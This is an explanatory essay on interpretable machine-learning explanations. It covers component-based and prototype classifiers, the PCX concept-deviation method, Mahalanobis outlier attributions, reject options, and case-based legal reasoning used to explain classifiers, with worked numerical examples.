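On MNIST, CBC classified 99.32% of the test digits correctly. When Saralajew and colleagues gave it ten components, it nearly always learned one complete digit per class and so became a nearest-prototype classifier. With nine components, too few for one per digit, it recognised a 1 mainly by the absence of an 8.

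On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the method used 5,000 components and a frozen encoder. The correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes for 82.4% of the images, close to the 82.8% achieved by AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. On average, a class had about five components with a probability above 0.75 of being required present and 2,782 with a probability above 0.75 of being required absent. A person could read the five, but the list of 2,782 is too long to read in practice.

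Training doesn't necessarily produce a complete description of the class either. One version of CBC learned to recognise a 4 by a corner on the left and the absence of strokes at the top and bottom, because that was enough to tell it from the other digits. The researchers then attacked the network by searching for a small change to the image that would fool it. The attack brightened a few pixels where a 9 has its top stroke, and the network rated the image as both a 4 and a 9. The three-way list didn't prevent this failure, but it made the cause easy to trace.

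### Confidence from almost no evidence

Saralajew and colleagues returned to the formula in 2024 and found a flaw in the division. If we multiply every $r^+$ and $r^-$ of a class by the same factor, the factor cancels out. In the example, a factor of 0.001 gives this:

| | Original figures | Scaled figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, required present | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| Curve, required absent | 0.80 | 0.0008 |
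| Bottom stroke, each way | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Lowest probability of "irrelevant" | 0.10 | 0.9991 |
| Numerator | 1.625 | 0.001625 |
| Denominator | 1.80 | 0.0018 |
| Result for "1" | 0.903 | 0.903 |

With the scaled figures, every component is more than 99.9% likely to be irrelevant to the digit 1, yet the network is as confident as before. A more extreme case is a class for which the curve and the stroke are completely irrelevant and the bar is required with a probability of only 0.001. If the image contains a perfect bar, the result is 0.001/0.001 = 1, so the network is fully confident because of a component that is almost certainly irrelevant according to its own probabilities.

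The formula correctly gives the probability of agreement *on the condition* that a component matters. That condition can be very unlikely, so it is a mistake to read the result as confidence in the class. If the result is read that way, an explanation that prints both it and the three-way list would contradict itself. The flaw also affects training, because infinitely many sets of figures give the same output and nothing steers the network towards a sensible set.

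### The repair and what it leaves open

The revision drops the "irrelevant" probability. Each class instead divides a fixed total of 1 among the components. If $b_{c,k}$ is the share of component $k$ and $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that it must be present, the new formula is

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{c,k} \left[ r_{c,k} \, d_k(x) + (1 - r_{c,k})(1 - d_k(x)) \right], \qquad \sum_k b_{c,k} = 1.$$

An irrelevant component now gets a share close to zero. The shares must add up to 1, so the components can no longer all be irrelevant to a class. If the network is completely uncertain whether the components should be present or absent, every $r_{c,k}$ is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 for any input.

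We can rewrite the example in this form by dividing each component's $r^+ + r^-$ by 1.80. The bar gets a share of 0.500 with $r = 1$, the curve 0.444 with $r = 0$, and the stroke 0.056 with $r = 0.5$. The result is 0.475 + 0.400 + 0.028 = 0.903, the same as before. This conversion works for any figures in the original formula, so the repair doesn't change which outputs the model can produce. In the extreme case, the bar gets a share of 1 and the result is still 1, but the display now shows that the whole decision depends on one component, so a reader can object to that.

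Even after the repair, an image can score highly for a class when the network detects none of the components in it, perhaps because the image is blank. In the example, the absent curve still contributes its full 0.444 and the stroke contributes 0.028, so a blank image scores 0.472 for the digit 1. A class defined only by absences would score 1. In the ImageNet case, if the five required and 2,782 unwanted components were the only ones that counted, and counted fully, an image containing none of them would score 2,782/2,787, or about 0.998, for an average class. This is only a rough illustration, because the real network also had some 2,200 components with less extreme values. Still, anyone who displays such a score should show separately how much of it comes from components that are present.

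Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIP-Net's final layer with their own and kept the same type of encoder. The repaired version did well in the reported tests.

| Final layer | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Repaired CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Repaired CBC, presence only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

They attribute the gain over PIP-Net to using absent components, since accuracy fell sharply without them. That can't be the whole explanation, because PIP-Net doesn't use absent components either and reaches 84.3% on birds. A variation on one of their thought experiments shows what may be happening. In it, species A and B share four features, and A has a fifth. If only presence counts and each class's shares add up to 1, a photograph of A satisfies all five of A's conditions and all four of B's, so both classes score 1. If B also requires the fifth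 feature to be absent, B's score on that photograph drops to 4/5, breaking the tie.

PIP-Net can also break the tie through its weights, which can differ between classes. With weights of 1 for A's features and 1.1 for B's, a photograph of A scores 5 for A and 4.4 for B, and a photograph of B scores 4 for A and 4.4 for B, so both are classified correctly. Unequal weights may partly explain the gap between the two jays. A network therefore seems to need either to count absent components as evidence or to give classes different total weights, which makes their totals harder to compare.

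A small version without an encoder compares raw MNIST images with 20 components. Its accuracy rose from 81.8% with the original formula to 87.4% with the repaired one. Since both formulas can produce the same outputs, the gain probably comes from easier training. The researchers observed that the original version learned redundant components. A comparable model with unconstrained weights reached 92.2%, so the readable form was about five points less accurate on this task. The researchers also prove a lower limit on how much an input must change before its class can change. In the versions with an encoder, this limit applies to changes in the internal vector, not in the photograph.

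Saralajew and colleagues call only the small version fully interpretable. They call the version with an encoder "partially interpretable", because the encoder that decides what counts as a detection is opaque. Unlike ProtoPNet, the revision doesn't tie its components to real training patches, and the researchers could not interpret some of them. One of these made the largest contribution when the network correctly recognised a fish crow, but it counted towards the rival class, the common raven. When the network correctly recognised a cardinal, part of the evidence was the absence of a component that represented water in the background. This condition helped on the test images because most cardinals in the dataset appear away from the coast, but a cardinal photographed beside a lake would not meet it.

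## How are deviations measured and shown for each component?

ProtoPNet and CBC reach a decision by matching components. For other networks, engineers can measure which internal features the network relied on for an input and compare that pattern with what is usual for the class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. In PCX, a component is a feature inside the network, and the *deviation* on a component is the measured difference between the input and its reference type.

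### Measuring what the network relied on

Each channel in a layer of an image network responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. PCX treats every channel of one chosen layer as a concept. The channels have no names, so a person looks at the parts of training images where a channel mattered most and gives it a name, such as "feathers".

A channel can respond strongly and still have little effect on the outcome. PCX therefore works with *concept relevance*, a number saying how much an internal feature contributed to one prediction. It starts from the network's score for the predicted class and passes that score back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. The rule, known as layer-wise relevance propagation, is

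$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. PCX adds up the relevance of a channel over all positions in the image and divides by the total size of all relevances in the layer, so the result is a percentage. It can be negative. A layer with 512 channels turns each prediction into a vector $\nu$ of 512 such percentages.

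### Finding the usual patterns and comparing

PCX computes these vectors for the training images of a class and then describes how they are distributed with a *Gaussian mixture*, a set of bell-shaped clouds. For class $k$,

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (its width in every direction) and a weight $\lambda$ (the share of the class it represents). The centres are the prototypes. Like k-means centres, they are not real images, so the display shows the training image closest to each centre. The user has to choose the number of clouds.

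PCX uses the mixture to compute two results for a new prediction. The log-likelihood, $\log p^k(\nu)$, measures how usual the prediction's pattern is for the class. PCX also assigns the prediction to the single cloud that gives it the highest density. This assignment ignores the clouds' weights, so small groups are not at a disadvantage, but the log-likelihood includes them. If two clouds have the same shape and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a member of the smaller one scores $\log 9$, or about 2.2, lower than an equally central member of the larger one. It therefore looks a little more unusual only because its group is rare.

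The comparison subtracts the prototype's values from the input's, $\Delta = \nu - \mu$. A large positive entry means that the input overuses a concept relative to the prototype, a large negative entry means that it underuses the concept, and a small entry means that the use is similar. In the main example of Dreyer and colleagues, a network recognises a flamingo, and the nearest prototype represents flamingos in water.

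| Concept | Relevance in this prediction | Relevance in the prototype | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4.6% | 4.3% | +0.3 | similar |
| Water | 4.3% | 2.3% | +2.0 | overused |
| Red colour | 1.3% | 4.3% | −3.0 | underused |

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the picture contains an unusual amount of water and that the bird is less red than expected. That is plausible, but the numbers measure what the network used, so the bird could be as red as any other while the network relied on different cues. The three concepts also make up only about a tenth of the relevance on either side, so the display leaves out most of the pattern.

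### When is a difference large?

With percentages, a change in one concept's relevance also changes the shares of the others. Suppose a layer has only three concepts, with raw relevances of 4, 4 and 2, or 40%, 40% and 20%. If only the third changes, rising to 12, the shares become 20%, 20% and 60%, and the display would mark the first two as underused by 20 points.

A difference also means little without the component's usual spread. If the relevance of water typically varies by 0.4 points among flamingos and that of red by 3 points (both figures are invented), water deviates by five times its usual spread and red by just one. A chart of raw differences would wrongly rank red above water. Dividing each difference by its component's standard deviation solves this, but only for components taken one at a time.

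In the invented weld example, suppose the width and height of the bead rise together in good welds, with a correlation of 0.9, because both depend on how much metal the welder deposits. One weld is one standard deviation wider and one standard deviation higher than usual. Another is equally wide but one standard deviation lower than usual. The two welds look equally ordinary in a table of separate deviations, since one standard deviation is common in either direction, but the second is odd because wide beads are hardly ever that low.

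The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised components with correlation $\rho$ it is

$$D^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta = \frac{\Delta_1^2 - 2\rho\,\Delta_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The first weld, with deviations (1, 1), gets 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. The second, with (1, −1), gets 3.8/0.19 = 20. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, describe a common cut-off for data that follow a bell curve. For two components it is 7.38, which one ordinary member in 40 exceeds by chance. By this cut-off, the first weld is unremarkable and the second is a clear outlier.

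Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also divide the distance among the components. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly among the players. In general it requires a calculation for every subset of components, but they prove that here it reduces to

$$\phi_k = \Delta_k \sum_j \omega_{jk} \Delta_j,$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The contributions add up to $D^2$. The formula gives the following for four welds.

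| Deviation in width, height | $D^2$ | From width | From height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1, −1 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2, 0 | 21.05 | 21.05 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 7.37 | 11.58 | −4.21 |

In the last two rows, the weld with two deviations is less unusual than the weld with one. A wide bead is expected to be high as well, so the contribution of height is negative.

A display can also show how much of the distance comes from the combination of components, but the amount depends on the convention used. For the flat, wide weld, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's pairwise version attributes 18.95 of the 20 to the pair. Dreyer and colleagues multiply out the same distance and keep the terms unchanged, which leaves 9.47 for the pair and 10.53 for the two components separately. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who prints such a figure should name the convention.

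PCX uses the covariance between concepts in its likelihood but not in its difference vector, so it can flag a prediction as unusual even when every concept's bar is short. It could in principle list pairs of concepts too, but 512 concepts form 130,816 pairs, and estimating their covariances takes a lot of data. The bird dataset has about 30 training images per class, and a covariance matrix computed from 30 vectors of length 512 cannot be inverted without further assumptions. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few examples.

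### How well PCX finds unusual predictions

Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes on ImageNet with three networks. They compared prototypes built from relevances with prototypes built from activations, which measure only how strongly a channel responds.

- For faithfulness, they switched off concepts one after another, starting with the most relevant ones in the nearest prototype, and measured how far the score of the class fell.
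- For stability, they computed five prototypes on each of ten subsets of the data and measured how similar the results were.
- For coverage, they took eight classes from one animal family, such as eight breeds of terrier, with one prototype each, and counted how often a new image went to the prototype of its own class. Chance is 12.5%.
- For outlier detection, they added images from five other classes of the same family and checked whether these got lower likelihoods. The measure is AUROC.

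The figures are for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over layers. Higher is better.

| Test | Relevances | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |

Relevances distinguish related classes much better but are somewhat less stable. The gain in faithfulness is small, though larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.11. The faithfulness test also concerns the ranking of concepts in the prototype. None of the four tests checks whether a concept that PCX marks as overused affected the prediction.

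The covariance helps, as expected from the weld example. Using plain distances to the same centres instead lowers the outlier detection score from 82.8 to 77.7 for EfficientNet and by less than two points for the other two networks.

An outlier score of 70.9 to 82.8 means that many images of a related breed pass as ordinary. Inputs of a completely different kind, such as a photograph of a room given to a bird classifier, are easier to detect. These are called *out-of-distribution* inputs because they are unlike the model's training data. For networks trained on birds, PCX reached an average AUROC of 98.0 on such inputs, compared with 92.0 for a method that uses only the network's confidence and 87.4 for Energy, an established detector. Energy was slightly better for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (89.5 against 87.2) and ImageNet (99.6 against 99.1). PCX doesn't consistently beat specialised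 detectors, but it lists concepts that may explain why an input was flagged.

Dreyer and colleagues show such lists for four ImageNet pictures with low likelihoods. In one, an ostrich stood behind a fence, and the network relied heavily on the fence. In another, the eagle was a museum exhibit hanging in a room, so the concepts for its usual surroundings were missing. The other two showed a badly blurred ambulance and an orange cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. The network classified all four correctly. A flag from PCX means that the network's reasons were unusual, but its answer may still be right.

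*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to networks that locate objects in drone images of floods. In one image, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. The column of differences showed that it had overused a concept for the side windows of white vehicles, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. This is a good example of what the method is for, but a single chosen case doesn't show how many mistakes it catches. Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study.

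### Faults in the data become part of the reference type

PCX also turned up a good many faults in ImageNet. With eight prototypes per class, some prototypes stood for things that don't belong there.

| ImageNet class | What one or more prototypes represented |
|---|---|
| Tiger cat | tigers |
| Passenger car (of a train) | buses and cars |
| Lacewing (an insect) | butterflies called leopard lacewings |
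| Carton | cats sitting in cartons; a watermark over the whole picture |
| White wolf | wolves behind fences |
| Windsor tie, milk can | blurred, low-resolution pictures |
| Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | soldiers in uniform with their heads cropped off |

Finding faulty prototypes helps whoever maintains the data, but they are a problem when explaining a single input, because its deviations are measured against a faulty standard. The nearest prototype for a sleeping cat was a tiger. PCX also rated a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as an ordinary Windsor tie, because the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

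A close match can be a reason for caution if the prototype itself is poor. Heydari and colleagues found four prototypes for cars: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a group of blurred vehicles that covered 11% of the training examples. They suggest warning the user whenever a new detection falls into the blurred group, however well it fits. Someone must first inspect the prototypes and mark the bad ones.

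### Tables: which columns matter in both cases?

For tables the components already have names and units, and the difficulty is that there may be too many of them. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, propose highlighting a few columns, which they call *alike parts*. They compute how important each feature was for the classification of the input and, separately, for that of its nearest prototype. Most of their examples use SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. With $\phi_l(x)$ for the importance of feature $l$ in case $x$, the weight of the feature for input $x$ and prototype $p$ is

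$$w_l = \frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(x)^2} \cdot \frac{\phi_l(p)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(p)^2}.$$

A mask then keeps the features whose weight is above average. In the paper's example, a classifier judges the quality of an apple. The importances below come from the paper, and the last column shows the results of applying the formula to them.

| Feature | Importance for the apple | Importance for the prototype | $w_l$ |
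|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.013 |
| Weight | −1.08 | −0.20 | 0.000 |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.049 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0.000 |
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.234 |
| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0.000 |

The average weight is 0.042, so the mask keeps sweetness and ripeness. The paper's table also marks size, but its weights don't match those given by the printed formula. The extended version, *Alike Parts*, offers other rules for the mask, and one that keeps the $\lceil\sqrt{d}\rceil$ highest of $d$ weights would also include size. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a reader sees two highlighted features or three.

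The name "alike parts" is easy to misread because a highlighted feature is one that mattered for both classifications, and its values may be far apart. In a diabetes dataset, the method highlights glucose for a patient with a reading of 102 and a prototype with a reading of 62. It leaves out skin thickness and insulin, although the patient and prototype both have 0 for each.

Squaring the importances also removes their sign. Juiciness has a small importance for both the apple and the prototype, but with opposite signs. If both importances were large, the mask would mark juiciness as alike even though it had pushed the two predictions in opposite directions. *Alike Parts* makes dropping the sign optional.

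Karolczak and Stefanowski also add the weights to the objective for selecting prototypes, so that different prototypes draw on different features. For the diabetes patient, the new objective selected a prototype that shared three important features with the patient (glucose, age and a score for family history), whereas the original prototype shared only glucose. To test the change, they classified new cases by their nearest prototype. In the 2025 experiments, the new objective raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of three selection algorithms and six datasets. The 2026 experiments instead measured agreement with the original classifier, and the results were mixed. With SHAP, the new objective did better than the old one in seven combinations, worse in eight and equally well in three. A test over the results gave a p-value of about 0.068, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

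These experiments evaluate the choice of prototypes but do not test whether the highlighting is useful. The 2025 abstract claims that the method improves user comprehension, but the 2026 version calls this a hypothesis that still needs a user study.

### Bars, tables and patches

The display determines which of these numbers a reader notices. Signed bars, one per component, suit the differences in PCX. A long bar to the left for "red colour" is quick to read, and the bars can be sorted. But the bars don't show the original values, so a difference of −3.0 looks the same whether relevance fell from 4.3% to 1.3% or from 30% to 27%.

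A side-by-side table, like the one for the weld, keeps the values and their units, but it needs components that people can measure. It also gives every row the same prominence, regardless of its influence on the classifier. A mask such as the one from alike parts can help by marking influential rows, preferably under a heading like "important in both cases".

For images, the usual display is a pair of patches. *Beyond Patches* (2025) draws a green box around the relevant region of the test image and red boxes around corresponding regions in training images, and prints what percentage of the decision each concept explains. This display shows where the images match but doesn't measure how much the patches differ. It has the advantage of including atypical features. For example, the prototypes represent cargo areas poorly because only some vehicles have one, but a cargo area can determine how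 those vehicles are classified.

*COMIX* (2025) pairs maps of the important regions in the test and training images. The model can search for matches separately for each feature or compute one distance over all features, and the experiments show a trade-off between the two. The single distance may be more accurate, but the decision then follows from the combination of features and no longer directly from the individual features shown.

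Some data, such as time series, have no obvious parts. The anomaly detector *ProtoX-AD* (2026) converts the nearest prototype from latent space back into a curve and shows it to explain the anomaly score. The prototypes correspond to different artificial alterations of the data, so the nearest one also suggests the kind of anomaly. The reader has to find exactly where the two curves differ.

I would show the deviations as bars or in a table, use patches to explain what each component is, and print the overall distance beside them. If that distance is large but all the bars are short, the reader knows that the combination of deviations is unusual.

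### When nothing matches well

A classifier with a *reject option* can decline to answer when it is too uncertain. For classifiers that choose the nearest prototype, a common measure of certainty is relative similarity,

$$r(x) = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+},$$

where $d^+$ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The classifier rejects the input if $r(x)$ is below a threshold $\theta$. Take one component, a prototype at 0, a rival at 10 and a threshold of 0.5.

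| Input | $d^+$ | $d^-$ | $r(x)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 0.88 | accepted |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 0.38 | rejected |
| −20 | 400 | 900 | 0.38 | rejected |
| −13 | 169 | 529 | 0.52 | accepted |

The inputs 4 and −20 have the same score, but 4 lies between the two classes and −20 is far from both. Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues point out in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* that a doctor would need to know which applies to a patient. A borderline patient may be somewhere between healthy and ill. An outlier may have a condition that the system doesn't cover, or a faulty measurement that calls for repeating the test.

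The position of a rejected input determines whether it is borderline or an outlier. For two prototypes, the accepted inputs around each one fill a ball, which in the example runs from −13.66 to 3.66. Two cones joined at their bases form a double cone between the prototypes, with a prototype at each tip. A rejected input inside the double cone is borderline, and any other rejected input is an outlier.

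Another consequence of the ball is that the classifier in the example accepts −13, which is more than three times as far from the prototype as the rejected 4. Relative similarity measures whether one class is clearly closer than the other, so an accepted input need not resemble its prototype. A display should therefore show the plain distance as well.

Brinkrolf and colleagues tried the method on data from 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours, described by 32 steroid measurements. They altered accepted cases in ways that should make the method reject them as either borderline or outliers. Mixing a benign and a malignant case in roughly equal parts made 76% to 82% of the results borderline and fewer than 0.2% outliers. Adding very strong noise to five measurements made 61% outliers and 7% borderline. The distinction was less clear with moderate noise, where a standard deviation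 of 1 made 11% borderline and 6% outliers. The method handles only two classes so far, and it doesn't report which measurement caused the rejection.

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, do name measurements. They look for the smallest change that would get the input accepted,

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad r(x') \geq \theta.$$

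Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few features. In the example, the input 4 would have to fall to 3.66 and the input −20 rise to −13.66. The size of the change helps tell the two cases apart, but −13.66 is still a strange value. The explanation gives the change needed to cross the threshold, and a value just past the threshold may be far from typical.

The certainty measure also determines which inputs the classifier can reject. Artelt and colleagues consider one alternative, the distance to the boundary between the classes. Their formula gives the input 4 a score of 0.1 and the input −20 a score of 2.5, so the outlier counts as more certain. To catch inputs that match no prototype, a developer needs another measure, such as relative similarity or the likelihood in PCX.

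For classifiers without prototypes, *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) fits a simple model to the reject option near the input. It explains the rejection with either that model or the smallest change to the input that would avoid rejection, computed from the model. The smallest changes were simple but identified fewer of the features that mattered. For the adrenal patients, such an explanation could include one abnormal steroid and omit another.

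## When does a difference from an earlier case matter?

Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan, and the display compares the applicant with an earlier customer whose loan the bank approved. The applicant earns more and owes more than that customer. A statistical comparison like the one in PCX would list both differences as deviations, even though the higher income strengthens the case for approval and only the higher debt weakens it.

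When a lawyer cites a precedent, an earlier case with a known decision, the other side will point out how the new case differs. Researchers in AI and law have worked out which of those differences matter.

### Factors for and against

The programs HYPO, by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, and CATO, a later one by Vincent Aleven, generate arguments about the misuse of trade secrets under US law. Both use *factors*, patterns of facts that tend to favour one side. CATO has 13 factors for the plaintiff, who claims that someone misused a secret, and 13 for the defendant. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes CATO's arguments as having three steps. One side cites a precedent with the outcome it wants, the other side points to a difference or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies.

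*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) gives an example in which the plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. In both cases the plaintiff took measures to protect a secret but also disclosed it to outsiders. The cases differ in four ways.

| Difference | Side the factor favours | Effect on the new plaintiff's case |
|---|---|---|
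| Only the earlier defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | weaker |
| Only the new defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff | stronger |
| Only the earlier information was obtainable elsewhere | defendant | stronger |
| Only the new product can be reverse-engineered | defendant | weaker |

The defendant can use only the first and last differences. The other two make the new case stronger than the precedent.

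John Horty developed this practice into a theory of when precedents settle a new case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes its two versions. In the *result model*, a precedent shows that all the factors for the winner together outweighed all those for the loser. By the *a fortiori* rule, a new case must be decided the same way if it has at least the same factors for the winner and no additional ones for the loser, because the winner's side is then at least as strong as before.

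In the *reason model*, the judge also states which factors were sufficient for the decision. If the judge in the precedent relied on the deception alone, a later plaintiff who was deceived but took no security measures could still rely on that precedent. Under the result model she couldn't, because her case lacks a factor that was present in the earlier one.

### The loan example

Income and debt are amounts, so they need an ordering instead of a yes or no. The legal literature calls such a feature a *dimension*. Write $c_d$ for the value of dimension $d$ in the precedent and $x_d$ for its value in the new case, and let $c_d \preceq_s x_d$ mean that the new value is at least as good for outcome $s$. A precedent with outcome $s$ *forces* that outcome in the new case if $c_d \preceq_s x_d$ for every $d$. The relevant differences are the dimensions on which this fails,

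$$D(c, x) = \{\, d : c_d \not\preceq_s x_d \,\},$$

so the precedent forces the outcome exactly when this set is empty.

Suppose the bank approved a loan for a customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, both in thousands. Higher income favours approval and higher debt counts against it.

| New applicant | Income | Debt | Relevant differences | Does the precedent force approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
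| A | 45 | 8 | none | yes |
| B | 45 | 12 | debt | no |
| C | 38 | 4 | income | no |

Applicant C earns slightly less than the earlier customer but owes much less, and many lenders would probably prefer C. The rule does not decide C's case because it does not specify how much lower debt makes up for lower income. As a result, nobody has to choose weights, unlike in the weld example, where doubling one weight reversed the result.

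The bank can still approve an applicant whose case is open. Precedent would force it to refuse B only if it had already refused someone at least as good as B on both dimensions, such as an applicant with an income of 46 and a debt of 11.

Precedents can also conflict. If the bank once refused someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 7, that refusal applies to A, who earns less and owes more. The earlier approval also applies to A, so the two precedents force opposite outcomes.

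### Using the rule to explain a classifier

Prakken and Ratsma treat a classifier's training examples as precedents and their labels as the decisions. Their method requires those examples, the classifier's output and information about which outcome a higher value of each feature favours. It doesn't require access to the classifier's internal workings. It handles only two outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse".

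If the classifier approves applicant B, the explanation first cites the approved customer with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. It then raises the objection that B has more debt, and replies that B's higher income compensates for this. This shows the reader that the precedent supports approval only if 5 more in income makes up for 2 more in debt, an assumption the reader can accept or reject.

The method also allows the reply that a difference doesn't matter, even if nothing is named that compensates for it. This is partly why Prakken and Ratsma can prove that the defence of the output always succeeds if there is a suitable precedent to cite and every objection has a permitted reply, even when other precedents force the opposite outcome. A successful defence is therefore no evidence that the classifier was right, and the reader should look at the assumptions it relied on.

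The argument also doesn't show how the classifier reached its output, as Prakken and Ratsma say. The classifier may even break the a fortiori rule. For example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can approve the earlier customer and refuse A. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, can't do this if its weight for income is positive and its weight for debt is negative.

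Bench-Capon also objects that the explanation lists possible replies to a difference without showing which is better. In the trade-secret example, the plaintiff can answer the lack of deception by pointing to the bribery, or by arguing that the new information was not obtainable elsewhere. The first reply is clearly better, since bribery and deception are both improper means of getting a secret. Bench-Capon would group the factors by legal issue. The bribery already establishes improper means, so the explanation would no longer mention the lack of deception.

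Prakken and Ratsma designed their model so that others could add such knowledge. Some later models arrange factors in a hierarchy, with basic factors supporting intermediate ones. Bench-Capon objected that these models don't account for how strongly the basic factors establish an intermediate one. Prakken and van Woerkom reply in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* (2025).

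### How often precedents conflict, and how much they cover

Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on three datasets: mushrooms that are edible or poisonous, customers who left or stayed with a telephone company ("Churn"), and applicants to a master's programme. They treated each case in turn as the new one and used the rest as precedents. The "no conflict" column gives the share of cases for which no precedent forced the wrong outcome. The "covered" column gives the share for which at least one precedent forced the right outcome.

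| Dataset | Cases | No conflict | Covered | Equally good precedents per case, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 82 |
| Churn | 7,032 | 48.4% | 91.5% | 77 |
| Admission | 500 | 79.8% | 92.0% | 106 |

On Churn, more than half of the customers also had a precedent for the opposite outcome, so an explanation could cite a perfect precedent for either answer. When Prakken and Ratsma used a real classifier's predictions on Churn, they found a precedent without relevant differences for 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the incorrect ones. Finding such a precedent on Churn is therefore almost no help in judging whether the prediction is right. The gap was wider on Admission, where they found one for 95.1% of the correct predictions and 68.8% of the incorrect ones.

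The last column shows another problem. About 80 or 100 precedents are equally good, so the choice of which one to show the reader is largely arbitrary.

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, note that all three datasets appear to be at least partly synthetic. They added records of real people from the debate over COMPAS, a program that US authorities use to predict reoffending. Each record's label shows whether the person went to jail for a new offence within two years. Only 8.1% of the 5,873 cases were free of conflict.

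Two unusual people account for much of this. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. Under the rule, everyone who looks no riskier than him on any dimension must get the label "did not reoffend". That covers 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour, who did reoffend. Because of her case, about 5,000 people must get the label "did reoffend".

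Both are *landmarks*, cases whose outcome no other precedent forces. Every outcome that the dataset forces follows from its 88 landmarks alone, so someone auditing the data can inspect those instead of all 5,873 cases. It also means that one odd case can affect thousands of others.

Van Woerkom and colleagues also relabelled a simplified version of the data using a short list of rules based on age and prior offences. All the conflicts disappeared, and six landmarks were enough for 907 cases. The original conflicts were common largely because people with similar records go on to do different things.

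### Where do the directions come from?

The directions are obvious for income and debt, and an expert may know them for other features. Prakken and Ratsma took them from the data. If a feature correlated positively with an outcome, they treated higher values as favouring that outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues criticise using simple correlations this way, because a rare category always has a correlation close to zero. In the COMPAS data, people recorded as Asian made up 0.4% of the cases and had the lowest reoffending rate of any racial group, but their correlation placed them near the middle of the groups. Van Woerkom and colleagues left race out of their own analysis and took the directions from a logistic regression, which considers all features together.

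On Churn, this change alone had a huge effect. After removing duplicates, they had 7,010 cases.

| Source of the directions | No conflict | Landmarks | Covered by another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 59.2% | 1,259 | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 95.6% | 6,009 | 14% |

They take the rise in consistency as a sign that logistic regression is the better method. The last column, which follows from the number of landmarks, makes this less convincing, because precedents that rarely apply to another case have few chances to conflict. On a simulated dataset about welfare benefits, logistic regression lowered the share without conflict from 71.1% to 48.5%. If two reasonable ways of setting the directions differ this much, a display should state the directions so that the reader can dispute them.

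Some features have no single direction. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, both high and low blood pressure suggest disease. Weld bead height is similar. An engineer can often solve this by using two dimensions, the amount above the normal range and the amount below it, each of which counts against acceptance.

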